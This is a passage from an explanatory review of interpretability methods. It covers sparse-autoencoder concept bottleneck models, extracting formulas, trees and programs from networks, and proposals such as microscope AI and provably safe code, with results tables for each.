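2. Remove units that are never or rarely active, as long as this hardly affects how well the backbone's last layer can classify the rebuilt activations.
3. Show each remaining unit's ten most activating images to GPT-4.1, a language model that also accepts images, with the regions that matter most highlighted. Add ten images that don't activate the unit, half of them chosen for their similarity to the first ten. Ask for a short description that doesn't name a class, then merge descriptions that mean almost the same thing.
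4. For each concept, select up to about 1,000 images, half of which activate the unit. Have GPT-4.1 mark the concept as present or absent in each. It sees the images in grids of 25, alongside a reference grid of the unit's 25 most activating images.
5. Train a new concept projection to predict these marks from the backbone's features, ignoring every image and concept that GPT-4.1 didn't mark.
6. Fit a sparse linear head on the concept scores, using the elastic net.

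To set the cut-off in step 2, the researchers measure the "recovered loss",

1 − (L(â) − L(a)) / (L(0) − L(a))

where L is the backbone's classification loss when its last layer receives the activations in brackets. A perfect reconstruction gives 1, and a reconstruction no better than a list of zeros gives 0. They allow pruning to lower this figure by about one percentage point.

The table shows the size of each SAE and the number of concepts in the finished model. The last column gives the accuracy recovered when the pruned SAE's reconstruction replaces the backbone's activations. For the skin lesions, accuracy means balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each diagnosis so that rare diagnoses count as much as common ones.

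| Dataset | Numbers in the layer | SAE units | Average active units | Final concepts | Accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 512 | 512 | 7.7 | 278 | 98.4% |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 2,048 | 512 | 17.1 | 73 | 96.8% |
| ImageNet | 2,048 | 8,192 | 39.2 | 2,648 | 96.6% |

Only the ImageNet SAE has more units than the layer has neurons. The SAEs for the other two datasets can't yield more concepts than there are neurons, so their usefulness doesn't depend on superposition being common.

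### Why the names need a second test

The units already have scores and names after step 3, but De Santis and colleagues decided against fitting the head on them directly because a name is only a hypothesis about what a unit responds to, and such hypotheses are hard to check. For example, GPT-4.1 gave some skin-lesion units names related to skin tone, probably because the highlighting in the images drew its attention to the skin around a mole.

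If the head used such a unit directly, the wrong name would appear in every explanation. With a new concept projection, training instead fits the "blue-white veil" score to whether GPT-4.1 detects a veil in each training image, whatever the original unit responded to. The SAE is then no longer needed, and the deployed system contains only the backbone, the concept projection and the head.

This makes the names more reliable but weakens the claim that the concepts come from the network. The candidate concepts come from the SAE's units, but the finished model uses new scores that may differ from those units. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the concept projection also remains a black box, as in other CBMs.

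The quality of the marks also limits the scores. On the bird photographs, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human attribute labels 69.5% of the time when given a reference grid and 65.9% without one. Showing it one image at a time raised agreement to 74.0%, but for ImageNet this would have increased the cost from $370 to $9,250. The human labels are noisy, so these figures understate GPT-4.1's accuracy.

Reference images might also mislead GPT-4.1. The researchers replaced five of the 25 with images of a different bird attribute, then checked whether the model would mistake that attribute for the named one. It wrongly marked the named attribute as present in 23.2% of images showing the second attribute, compared with 19.8% of other images without the named attribute. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 293 images showing the second attribute, the test can't rule out a modest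 effect.

### Counting the concepts behind a decision

NEC, the earlier measure of sparsity, counts the non-zero weights for each class. De Santis and colleagues argue that this is too restrictive when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model. Yet one class can need many concepts to cover different situations, such as peeled pineapples and pineapples in a field, even if each photograph involves only a few.

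Their number of contributing concepts (NCC) counts contributions instead of weights. For one image and one class, let uⱼ be the absolute value of concept j's score multiplied by its weight. Sort these contributions from largest to smallest and find the smallest k for which

u₍₁₎ + … + u₍ₖ₎ ≥ τ (u₁ + … + u_K)

where K is the number of concepts and τ is the share of the total to cover, which they set to 0.95. NCC is the average of k over all images and classes.

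Suppose six concepts contribute 4.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 to the score for a species. The total is 8.0, so the threshold is 7.6. The three largest add up to 7.5 and the four largest to 7.8, so k is 4, while NEC would count all six. With τ = 1, the two measures are equal unless a score is exactly zero. Because NCC averages over every class, a model can have an NCC of 5 and still need more than five concepts to explain the class it predicts.

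The next table compares models at equal NCC. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy at an NCC of 5, then the average over six NCC levels from 5 to 30. The skin-lesion figures are balanced accuracies.

| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full backbone | 76.7 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1 / 71.1 | 64.3 / 67.3 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| VLG-CBM, changed labels | 69.1 / 72.3 | 64.6 / 70.8 | – |
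| DN-CBM, smaller backbone | 38.2 / 49.0 | 39.9 / 52.9 | 46.7 / 57.2 |
| DN-CBM, larger backbone | 48.1 / 66.2 | 42.5 / 53.6 | 60.2 / 70.0 |
| Mechanistic CBM | 73.7 / 74.2 | 70.1 / 71.5 | 72.2 / 73.6 |

At an NCC of 5, Mechanistic CBM is 3.0 to 5.2 points below the backbone and more accurate than every other concept model in the table. But the table uses a modified VLG-CBM that checks every image for each concept, not only images from the classes the concept was listed for. De Santis and colleagues exclude the original because its labels reveal the class. At an NEC of 5, Mechanistic CBM scored 72.5% on birds and 71.2% on ImageNet, 3.3 and 2.0 points below the original VLG-CBM.

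They also replaced their own concept names with random words on the bird data. The real concepts were more accurate at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the random words were similarly accurate from about 10 upwards. Five of the six NCC levels behind the second bird figure are at about 10 or above, so the first figure is better evidence that the concepts matter.

The model also predicts its own concepts fairly well. On test images, the average AUC of its concept scores was 0.90 for birds and 0.81 for skin lesions, compared with 0.62 and 0.73 for the modified VLG-CBM. The two methods got their labels from different sources, GPT-4.1 and an object detector, so part of the difference may come from the labelling.

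Replacing GPT-4.1 with an open labelling model, InternVL3.5, reduced accuracy at an NCC of 5 by only about two points on birds, but from 72.2% to 56.8% on ImageNet. The open model gave more units the same generic names, which left 1,768 ImageNet concepts after merging instead of 2,648.

### Reading the autoencoder's units directly

DN-CBM, a method from 2024, trains an SAE on CLIP's image features and fits the head on the SAE's units, without the second concept projection. It names each unit with the word whose CLIP vector is closest to the unit's column in D. Naming units this way requires no labeled images, but it restricts the method to CLIP backbones, and the method has no step for correcting bad names.

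In an example from De Santis and colleagues, DN-CBM misclassified a photograph of a great grey shrike as a scissor-tailed flycatcher, and its main reasons included "colors", "kramer" and "flea". For a photograph of a bridegroom, its top two reasons were "bridal" and "couple", which make sense. De Santis and colleagues developed a competing method and chose these examples, so the examples don't show how often the names fail.

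DN-CBM's low accuracies in the table may be partly due to its general-purpose backbone, since the other models used one trained on the birds or the skin lesions. On ImageNet, where general knowledge is more useful, the larger DN-CBM was slightly more accurate than the label-free CBM on average across the six levels.

XNNTab (2025) applies the same idea to tables. A network learns non-linear combinations of the columns, an SAE separates these into units, and the method gives each unit a readable description before a final layer makes the prediction. The paper reports better accuracy than standard interpretable models and similar accuracy to ordinary networks. Rudin's argument about tables with meaningful columns still applies.

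### Do autoencoder features beat simpler methods?

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether SAE features make better inputs for probes on language models. The researchers chose difficult conditions in which a set of clean concepts ought to help: few labels, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. SAE features sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding SAE probes to a collection of ordinary probes did not consistently improve on the ordinary probes alone.

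Stanford's *Methodological disaster zone* cites a similar result from AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and controlling concepts in language models, on which SAEs did worse than even simple baselines. The paper also describes training SAEs as more of an art than a science. De Santis and colleagues similarly found that no single group of settings worked for all their datasets, so they relied on several measurements and on looking at the images that activated a sample of units.

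These results concern performance, and an engineer might accept slightly weaker features if people could understand them. The case for SAEs would then depend on whether their units are easier to understand than the alternatives. De Santis and colleagues compare Mechanistic CBM with other concept models, but not with a version that gets its candidate concepts from single neurons.

An SAE also assumes that each concept is a straight direction whose length shows how strongly the concept is present. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* gives a counterexample. In a network that models a car on a hill, moving the activations in a straight line from one car position to another passes through states that produce garbled output. An SAE might need many units to cover one curved concept like this, and naming those units separately would hide that they belong together.

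### When people's concepts conflict with the network's

Engineers can also keep the concepts that people chose and use an SAE to look for missing ones. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect a missing concept from the contradictions it causes among the known ones.

They illustrate this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distances from the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But if the traveller goes deep underground, both distances shrink at once, which makes no sense without the concept of depth.

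To measure such a conflict, the researchers take a direction for each known concept from a CBM and a direction for each unit from an SAE. They compare directions by their effect on the answer, using a separate black-box network that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from the same activations. Let p be the probability that it gives to "yes", and let g list how much its score changes when each activation increases slightly. The similarity of two directions v and w is

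vᵀFw / √(vᵀFv · wᵀFw), where F is the average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ

over training inputs near the boundary between "yes" and "no". It lies between −1 and 1, and is positive if moving along v and moving along w tend to push the prediction the same way.

Two known concepts and a unit are "frustrated" if the sign of the similarity between the concepts differs from the sign of the product of their similarities to the unit. For example, suppose the concepts have a similarity of −0.4 to each other and each has a similarity of −0.5 to the unit, which gives a product of +0.25. Both concepts oppose the unit, which suggests that they should agree, but they also oppose each other. The frustration of a pair is the largest absolute value of this product among the units that conflict with the pair, and the overall score is the average over all pairs.

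By this definition, frustration can appear only if the black-box network is non-linear. If its score were a weighted sum of the activations, g would be the same for every input, all the similarities would be 1 or −1, and the signs would always agree.

Parisini and colleagues tested the measure on simulated data. The task was to decide whether a treasure lay within a fixed distance of a given point, using a signal that encoded the treasure's position. The CBM used only the two polar distances as concepts. Depth shortens both distances on a round Earth but doesn't affect them on a flat one. Across 50 simulations of each Earth, the frustration score was significantly higher on the round Earth (p = 0.005). When they replaced the task-based similarity with the ordinary angle between directions, the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.12).

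The simulation shows that the measure can detect a conflict the researchers built in. It is weaker evidence that ordinary angles can't detect it, since a non-significant difference may still be real. Parisini and colleagues also report frustration in real language and image tasks, where adding the missing concept made the known concepts match the network's more closely. But a high score doesn't identify the missing concept, so engineers still have to interpret the unit that caused the score.

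### Are the neurons readable after all?

Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who established that neurons are polysemantic, now disputes it. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he argued in his 15 October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others misread this evidence.

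He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. This explanation is better than a list of nouns because it can be used to predict how the neuron will respond to new images.

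Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new meanings from earlier, related ones during training. *I Can See Everything*, a thezvi blog post that quotes long passages of the essay, includes the example of a language neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. He estimates that about 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

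In GPT-2 XL, an older model, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* contrasts this with the 1.7% that he could interpret in 2023. As thezvi points out, though, the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable, because the models, the tools and the standard for counting a neuron as understood all differ.

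According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries that a neuron with a harmless meaning could contribute to something harmful when combined with other neurons. The essay has not been peer reviewed, and Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, with a technical paper to follow.

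*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the idea some support. It found that some of a language model's neurons describe its computations as sparsely as SAE features do, so researchers need no more neurons than SAE features to trace a computation. This doesn't show that people can name the neurons correctly.

If Cammarata is right, engineers could remove the SAE from a pipeline like Mechanistic CBM. They would ask a multimodal model to name the neurons directly, then label images and train the concept projection as before. This would avoid the SAE's information loss and the trial and error of training it. They could even fit a sparse head directly on the neurons, as Wong and colleagues did, but with more confidence in the neurons' names.

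They would still have to check those names, because a neuron can have "one main job" and still have side meanings that affect the prediction. If a text classifier lists "iy" as a reason, a reader won't guess that the comment contained "do it yourself". A head on raw neurons may also be less accurate than one on concept scores, as Oikarinen and colleagues found on three of their five datasets.

The finding may also not apply to the backbones in these pipelines. Cammarata's audits cover language models, and he writes that larger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. The bird models use only 512 neurons from a small image network, so those neurons may be among the hardest to name.

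## When can the network be discarded once it has done its work?

The pipelines in the last three sections keep a network in the deployed system, so someone has to find out what its features or concept scores respond to. Engineers can skip that work if the readable model makes predictions from the raw inputs on its own. They can test it by comparing its predictions with actual outcomes. If the predictions are accurate, the model need not be faithful to the network it came from. For example, a small tree that predicts deaths in intensive care well is useful even if the network relied on something else.

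Before the network can be discarded, the interpretable model has to be tested against real outcomes, because a model that agrees with the network may have copied its mistakes. The interpretable model also has to get its inputs without the network. This rules out most work with photographs, since a rule about black wings, for example, can't be applied until something has found the wings in the image.

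### Recovering force laws

Cranmer and colleagues tested the approach on physics simulations, where they knew the right answer in advance. Each simulation had four or eight particles moving in two or three dimensions under one of six kinds of force. The network's task was to predict every particle's acceleration at a given moment. They used a graph network, which works in three steps:

1. A message function takes two particles and computes a list of numbers, the "message" from one to the other.
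2. The network adds up the messages that each particle receives.
3. A node function takes this total and the particle's own properties, and computes its acceleration.

Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, since a particle's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass. But training rewards only correct accelerations, so the messages need not be forces.

Cranmer and colleagues give a rough argument that short messages will be linear transformations of the forces. If we ignore mass and assume that the node function φ is always right, then with one neighbour φ(e₁) = f₁, where e₁ is the message and f₁ is the force. With two neighbours, φ(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂ = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂). A well-behaved function with this property is linear. If a message has as many numbers as the force has components, φ can normally be inverted, so each message is a linear transformation of the force,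 such as a rotation. If a message has 100 numbers, many different messages give the same force, and they can contain anything that φ ignores.

The researchers therefore trained four versions. The standard version had 100 numbers per message, and nothing in its training encouraged it to use fewer. The "bottleneck" version had only two or three, matching the number of dimensions in the simulation. The other two versions had 100 numbers and a penalty. One penalized the numbers' absolute sizes (L1), and the other penalized how far their distributions departed from a fixed bell curve (KL).

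The first entry in each cell is R², the share of the variation in the main message numbers explained by a weighted sum of the true force components. The second entry shows whether symbolic regression then recovered the force law.

| Force and dimensions | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2 | 0.016 / no | 0.947 / yes | 0.004 / no | 0.185 / no |
| Charges, 3 | 0.013 / no | 0.980 / yes | 0.002 / no | 0.425 / no |
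| 1/r, 2 | 0.000 / no | 1.000 / yes | 1.000 / yes | 0.796 / yes |
| 1/r, 3 | 0.000 / no | 1.000 / yes | 1.000 / yes | 0.332 / yes |
| 1/r², 2 | 0.004 / no | 0.993 / yes | 0.990 / yes | 0.770 / no |
| 1/r², 3 | 0.002 / no | 0.994 / yes | 0.977 / yes | 0.214 / no |
| Springs, 2 | 0.032 / no | 1.000 / yes | 1.000 / yes | 0.883 / yes |
| Springs, 3 | 0.036 / no | 0.995 / yes | 1.000 / yes | 0.214 / yes |

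Without a constraint on the messages, they were almost unrelated to the forces. The L1 penalty made the messages represent the forces nearly perfectly, except for charged particles, where it failed completely. Yet in three dimensions the L1 network predicted the charged particles' accelerations better than the other three versions did, so one could not tell from its accuracy that its messages weren't forces.

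The bottleneck version recovered the law for charges, but only because Cranmer and colleagues set the message length to the right number. In another version, they had the network add up energies, so each message was a single number. This version also recovered the right form for charges, 0.0019q₁q₂/r, where q₁ and q₂ are the charges and r is the distance between them. They make no general claim about when the method will succeed.

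To get a formula from a message, they run symbolic regression on the number that varies most. The search returns the most accurate formula at each level of complexity. They choose the one that gives the largest drop in the logarithm of the error per unit of added complexity. For the 1/r force in two dimensions, going from complexity 14 to 16 cut the error from 2.48 to 0.47, or 0.84 per unit on this scale. Going on to 18 cut it only to 0.42, or 0.05 per unit. The rule therefore selects the formula at 16:

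message ≈ (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx) / r²

Here m₂ is the other particle's mass, and Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances to it. The horizontal part of a 1/r force is proportional to m₂Δx/r² and the vertical part to m₂Δy/r², so the expression is the true force law measured along a slanted axis.

The network was needed to find the formula. When the researchers ran the same search directly on the data for six particles, it returned a meaningless formula that fitted poorly.

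### A formula that did better than its network

For their second test, nobody knew the exact law. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and Cranmer and colleagues wanted to predict how dense the matter is around each of 215,854 simulated halos, compared with the average. They trained a graph network with the L1 penalty. Only one of its 100 message numbers varied noticeably, so they extracted formulas for that number and for the node function. Combined, these give

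density ≈ C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), where eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

M is a halo's mass, rᵢⱼ is the distance between halos i and j, and each C is a fitted constant. The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula the researchers designed by hand, though that formula had only three constants to adjust.

Because the formula is short, a reader can see how it works. The fitted value of C₇ is about 20, so a neighbour's contribution stays nearly constant up to a certain distance and then falls almost to zero. The hand-made formula has a similar cut-off, counting all the mass within 20 distance units and none beyond.

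The researchers then repeated the whole procedure without the densest 20% of halos and obtained a formula of the same form. The table shows the average errors.

| Model | Halos like those in training | Densest halos, left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula copies the network rather poorly. Its error is 28% higher than the network's on halos like those in the training data, which would count against it as an explanation of the network. But it describes dark matter better than the network does, because it still works for halos denser than any in the training data. This is one formula from one simulation, and simplified models can also do worse than their networks on new data.

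### Trees that copy a controller

Reinforcement learning trains a network to choose actions, such as steering a car, by rewarding good results. If a tree learns to copy the network only from the network's own trips, a small steering error can take the car to a part of the road that the network never visited, where the tree has no examples to follow.

Bastani and colleagues dealt with this problem in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). Their method, VIPER, repeats four steps:

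1. Run the current controller, which is the network in the first round and the latest tree after that, and record the situations it reaches.
2. Add these situations to the dataset, with the action that the network would take in each.
3. Resample the dataset so that situations where a mistake is costly appear more often.
4. Fit a decision tree with CART, a standard algorithm.

After a set number of rounds, VIPER returns the tree that performed best.

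*MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several agents, gives the weight for step 3 as V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a). V(s) is the total reward to expect from situation s if the network stays in control, and Q(s, a) is the total if the first action is a. Suppose steering left or right leads to totals of 10 and 9.9 on an empty road, but 10 and −90 on a cliff edge. The weights are then 0.1 and 100, so the cliff edge counts a thousand times as much. Fitting a small tree with these weights will place its few branches where they prevent disasters.

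The finished tree drives by itself, so engineers can judge it by how well it drives, but that doesn't show whether people can read it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER can grow trees too deep for anyone to work through by hand, even though a computer can always list the rules behind an action. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than those of the method it builds on, don't perform as well as they could for their size. A tree too large for a person to follow may still be useful to an engineer who wants to check its rules for safety with software.

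### From a network to a Python program

Some tasks need a program with a loop and a memory. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extract such programs automatically with a method called MIPS:

1. Train recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a "hidden state" as memory. Search for the smallest one that gets every test example right.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs.
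3. Group the hidden states into clusters, and match each cluster to a set of bits or whole numbers.
4. Record in a table how these bits or numbers change with each input, find short formulas that reproduce the table, and put them into a Python loop.

To see how step 3 works, suppose the hidden state is a single number that only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5 × (1, 2, 4, 5) + 0.2, and the network is probably storing the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5.

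In a network trained to add binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, enough to encode two bits. One bit was the current digit of the answer and the other was the carry. The resulting program does column addition in binary. At each position, it adds the two input digits and the carry, writes 1 if the total is odd, and carries 1 if the total is more than 1. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a language for checking programs, to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, which no number of test examples could establish for the network.

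Step 2 makes the extracted program much easier to read. For the task of adding the last five numbers in a list, the program extracted without this step used five intertwined variables with starting values such as 198 and 483. The program extracted with it stored the last five numbers and added them.

MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers had already removed every task that their networks couldn't learn, so this is the success rate of the extraction alone. GPT-4 Turbo, a long-outdated language model from 2023, solved 30 of the tasks from a few examples but failed 13 that MIPS solved. MIPS often failed when noise put a few wrong entries in the table, or when the network stored a quantity as a continuous value. For example, it failed on all three tasks that required finding the most common number so far.

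### Equal answers from different algorithms

The binary adder is correct regardless of how the network added the numbers. This matters because networks that give the same answers can work in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (10 + 3 = 1), but with 59 numbers instead of 12. Both of their main designs placed the numbers around circles but used the circles differently.

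One network used the Clock algorithm, which adds the angles of the two numbers. The other used the Pizza algorithm, which finds the point halfway between them. On an ordinary clock face, the pairs 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 12 and 1 all add up to 1, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line nearest the midpoint.

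This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the two algorithms give the scores

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

where w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza score is close to zero for nearly opposite numbers. The network makes up for this by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4% accurate, while the Clock network was 100% accurate.

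With only one circle left, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores. The Clock formula explained 75%, so a fairly good fit is weak evidence that a network uses a particular algorithm.

An engineer who needs modular addition can replace either network with the rule "add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 59", which is correct. How the network computes the answer matters if the network stays in use and the rule serves as an explanation of it. Someone who thought that the Pizza network added angles would have no reason to test nearly opposite numbers, where it is most likely to fail. It also matters to a scientist who studies how networks compute, because the rule describes both networks equally well.

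### Language models that write the features

All these methods extract the readable model from a network trained on the task. A newer approach uses a language model to write the inputs for a readable model. Label-free CBMs also used a language model to suggest concepts, but a network still had to score every image. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) works with DNA and RNA, which are strings of four letters. Its language model writes each feature as an explicit calculation, such as counting how many times C is followed by G. The deployed system can run these calculations without the language model.

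SeqMaestro fits sparse linear models, additive models and decision trees. Some use features from the language model and others use simpler ones, such as the letter at each position. The language model can propose its features all at once, revise them based on how well a fitted model performed, or write a new one for each split of a tree. SeqMaestro then cuts each model to its ten most important features and checks whether each feature reappears when the models are fitted to only part of the data, whether it predicts the answer by itself, and whether removing it lowers accuracy.

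Saveliev and colleagues tried this on four biological questions and measured accuracy on held-out sequences. One question concerned PTBP1, a protein that causes cells to include some sections of RNA and skip others. The models predicted the protein's effect from the 100 letters on either side of a section. The best model with language-model features had an AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.656 for the best model with simpler features. The useful signal was the amount of C and U across a whole region, which ten single positions can't capture.

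Every readable model had an AUC between 0.92 and 0.96 on another question, predicting where the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA pauses. Simple positions were enough for this question because the important letters lie at fixed distances from the pause. Boosted trees, the black-box comparison, were not meaningfully better than the readable models on any of the four questions.

The readable models were sometimes more complex than necessary. The third question was where a chemical mark that silences genes first returns after a cell copies its DNA. A decision tree predicted this with an AUC of 0.839, but using only the density of C followed by G gave 0.84.

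A language model may also write good features because it was trained on the relevant biology. For the fourth question, about the protein eIF4E, the researchers therefore withheld the protein's identity from the model. The features suggested that messages rich in G and C at every third letter are still translated when eIF4E is blocked. Saveliev and colleagues proposed that these messages attract more eIF4E to begin with, and found that the resistant messages do bind more of it.

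This is encouraging, but the binding data came from the same study as the labels. The comparison was between resistant and sensitive messages, so its result would have been the same whatever features SeqMaestro had found. The result supports part of the proposed mechanism but does not test the third-letter pattern.

### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease

A stronger test would take a pattern found inside a network and look for it in new patients. The interpretability company Goodfire reports such a case with Prima Mente, which builds AI models of biology. The two companies studied Pleiades, a Prima Mente model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Pleiades has 7 billion parameters, according to the biotechnology news outlet GEN.

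When the companies examined how the model detects the disease, they found that the lengths of the DNA fragments mattered most. They then trained a simple model on fragment lengths alone, and it had an AUC of 0.78. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page adds that the simple model "generalizes to an independent cohort".

Testing the pattern on the new patients matters more here than analyzing Pleiades further. Fragment lengths could differ between two groups because of how a clinic stored their blood, and a network would learn that difference as readily as a real sign of disease. Testing a second group whose samples were handled differently would expose the mistake. If the pattern holds in the second group, it is a fact about patients' blood, even if the companies misunderstood how Pleiades uses it.

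So far, the evidence for this claim comes from the companies' own reports, and Goodfire calls its test of the signal's robustness a pilot study. Confirmation by a separate research group would be much more convincing.

### Learning from a powerful model without deploying it

Two proposals for making advanced AI safe apply the same idea on a much larger scale. The first comes from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who led a team at OpenAI at the time. Another researcher wrote *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long discussions with him, and warns that it is an interpretation of his ideas. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.

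Olah worries about agents, AI systems that take actions in the world. He suggests that developers could instead train a model only to make predictions, study what it has learned, and let people act on that knowledge, an approach he calls "microscope AI". In his example, a microscope would give access to everything Google Translate has learned about language, not just the translations an ordinary user gets.

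The Alzheimer's work is a small example of such a microscope. People learned something about blood from a model and could check it without giving the model any power to act. The method is safest when people can easily test what they learn. If a model's knowledge suggested a drastic, one-time change to an economy, people could not test the change first and would have to rely on their interpretation of the model, so it would again matter whether that interpretation was faithful.

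Olah concedes that microscopes probably can't compete with agents, and he expects more from other uses of interpretability, such as checking models for faults before release. He hasn't entirely given up on microscopes, because the leading developers might be far enough ahead to avoid building agents for some time.

### Turning learned knowledge into verified code

The second proposal still relies on a machine, but replaces the network with ordinary code. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that the most powerful AI systems should consist of such code, with a mathematical proof that it meets its safety requirements. In their plan, neural networks discover the knowledge, people write the requirements with AI assistance, and AI systems then produce the code and the proof. Secure hardware would run only code that has a valid proof.

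They expect this to work because "the black box helps for learning, not for execution". Training can adjust a network's weights a little at a time in the direction that reduces the error, while a search through all possible programs has no such direction to follow. They argue that once training has found a good method, ordinary code can carry it out just as well.

The proof is about the code itself, so the code doesn't have to be faithful to the network. People don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof either, because checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker that is only 300 lines long.

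However, a proof covers only the requirements that people have written down. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that a rule such as "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to state precisely, and suggest starting with narrower ones, such as requiring valid credentials to enter a computer system. A proof about a drone's code also depends on an accurate mathematical description of its motors and sensors, and they list producing one among the unsolved problems. Many useful tasks have no precise requirement to prove the code against. For example, no formula defines what a tumour looks like, so verified code for finding tumours would still need testing on patients.

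### How much fits into a program?

Both proposals depend on extracting far more from a network than a force law or a binary adder. Olah responds to the problem of scale by arguing that researchers could translate a whole network into code that people understand, if they were willing to examine every neuron. He accepts that the code might be as long as the kernel of the Linux operating system. People could study that much code part by part, but nobody could trace a prediction through it by hand, so it would not be interpretable in the sense that small trees and formulas are.

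Tegmark and Omohundro instead argue that people need to understand only the requirements, however long the code is. They would also divide large proofs into small ones, for the same reason that Cranmer and colleagues searched for their formulas separately. They admit, though, that an AI might have to be an AGI before it could write out all its own knowledge as code, and that could be too late. As an alternative, they suggest having a second AI study the first one's network.

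MIPS, which Tegmark co-authored, is an early and still limited attempt at that alternative. It failed on almost half of its tasks, though they involved lists of only 10 or 20 numbers and networks with at most 81 numbers in their hidden state. Michaud and colleagues call it a modest first attempt and leave transformers, the design behind today's language models, to future work.

Cammarata's recent audit of Qwen3-32B is more encouraging for Olah's prediction that larger models would have clearer concepts, at least up to about human level. But even if every neuron were correctly named, someone would still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce an answer before they had a program.

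Tegmark and Omohundro also expect verified code to perform as well as the network it replaces. Experiments so far give little support for this outside simple physics and arithmetic. At the chip factory and in intensive care, single trees fitted with a network's help still predicted less well than the network. These trees were small, and much longer code might come closer to the network's performance, but nobody has yet shown this for a task such as translation.

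Using a network as a microscope doesn't require recovering everything it learned. Goodfire and Prima Mente took one fact from a model with 7 billion parameters, and that fact can be useful even if the rest of the model is never understood. Code that replaces a network has to do everything users need from the network, so it is likely to remain limited to small tasks for longer.

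## Can high accuracy hide concepts that mean nothing?

People know what the inputs to a force law or a small tree mean, because they are quantities such as mass or blood pressure. In a concept bottleneck model, the inputs are scores from a network, and each name is a claim about what its score measures. High accuracy is weak evidence for these claims. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) used random strings such as "hboxpfschan" as the concepts for sorting photographs into 100 ImageNet categories, and more than 85% of the predictions were correct. Predictions based on terms from Roman law were about as accurate.

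Schmalwasser and colleagues credit a 2024 replication, *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, with an earlier version of this finding. Srivastava and colleagues measured the effect by replacing the concept projection with random numbers and training only the head. Each cell below gives percentage accuracy at an NEC of 5 (about five concepts per class), then the average accuracy over six NEC levels from 5 to 30.

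| Dataset and backbone | Random directions | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6 / 77.5 | 84.1 / 85.4 | 88.6 / 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5 / 47.2 | 56.5 / 62.2 | 65.7 / 66.5 |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4 / 40.1 | 31.4 / 52.7 | 60.4 / 66.0 |
| Birds, backbone trained on birds | 68.9 / 73.4 | 53.5 / 69.1 | 75.8 / 75.8 |
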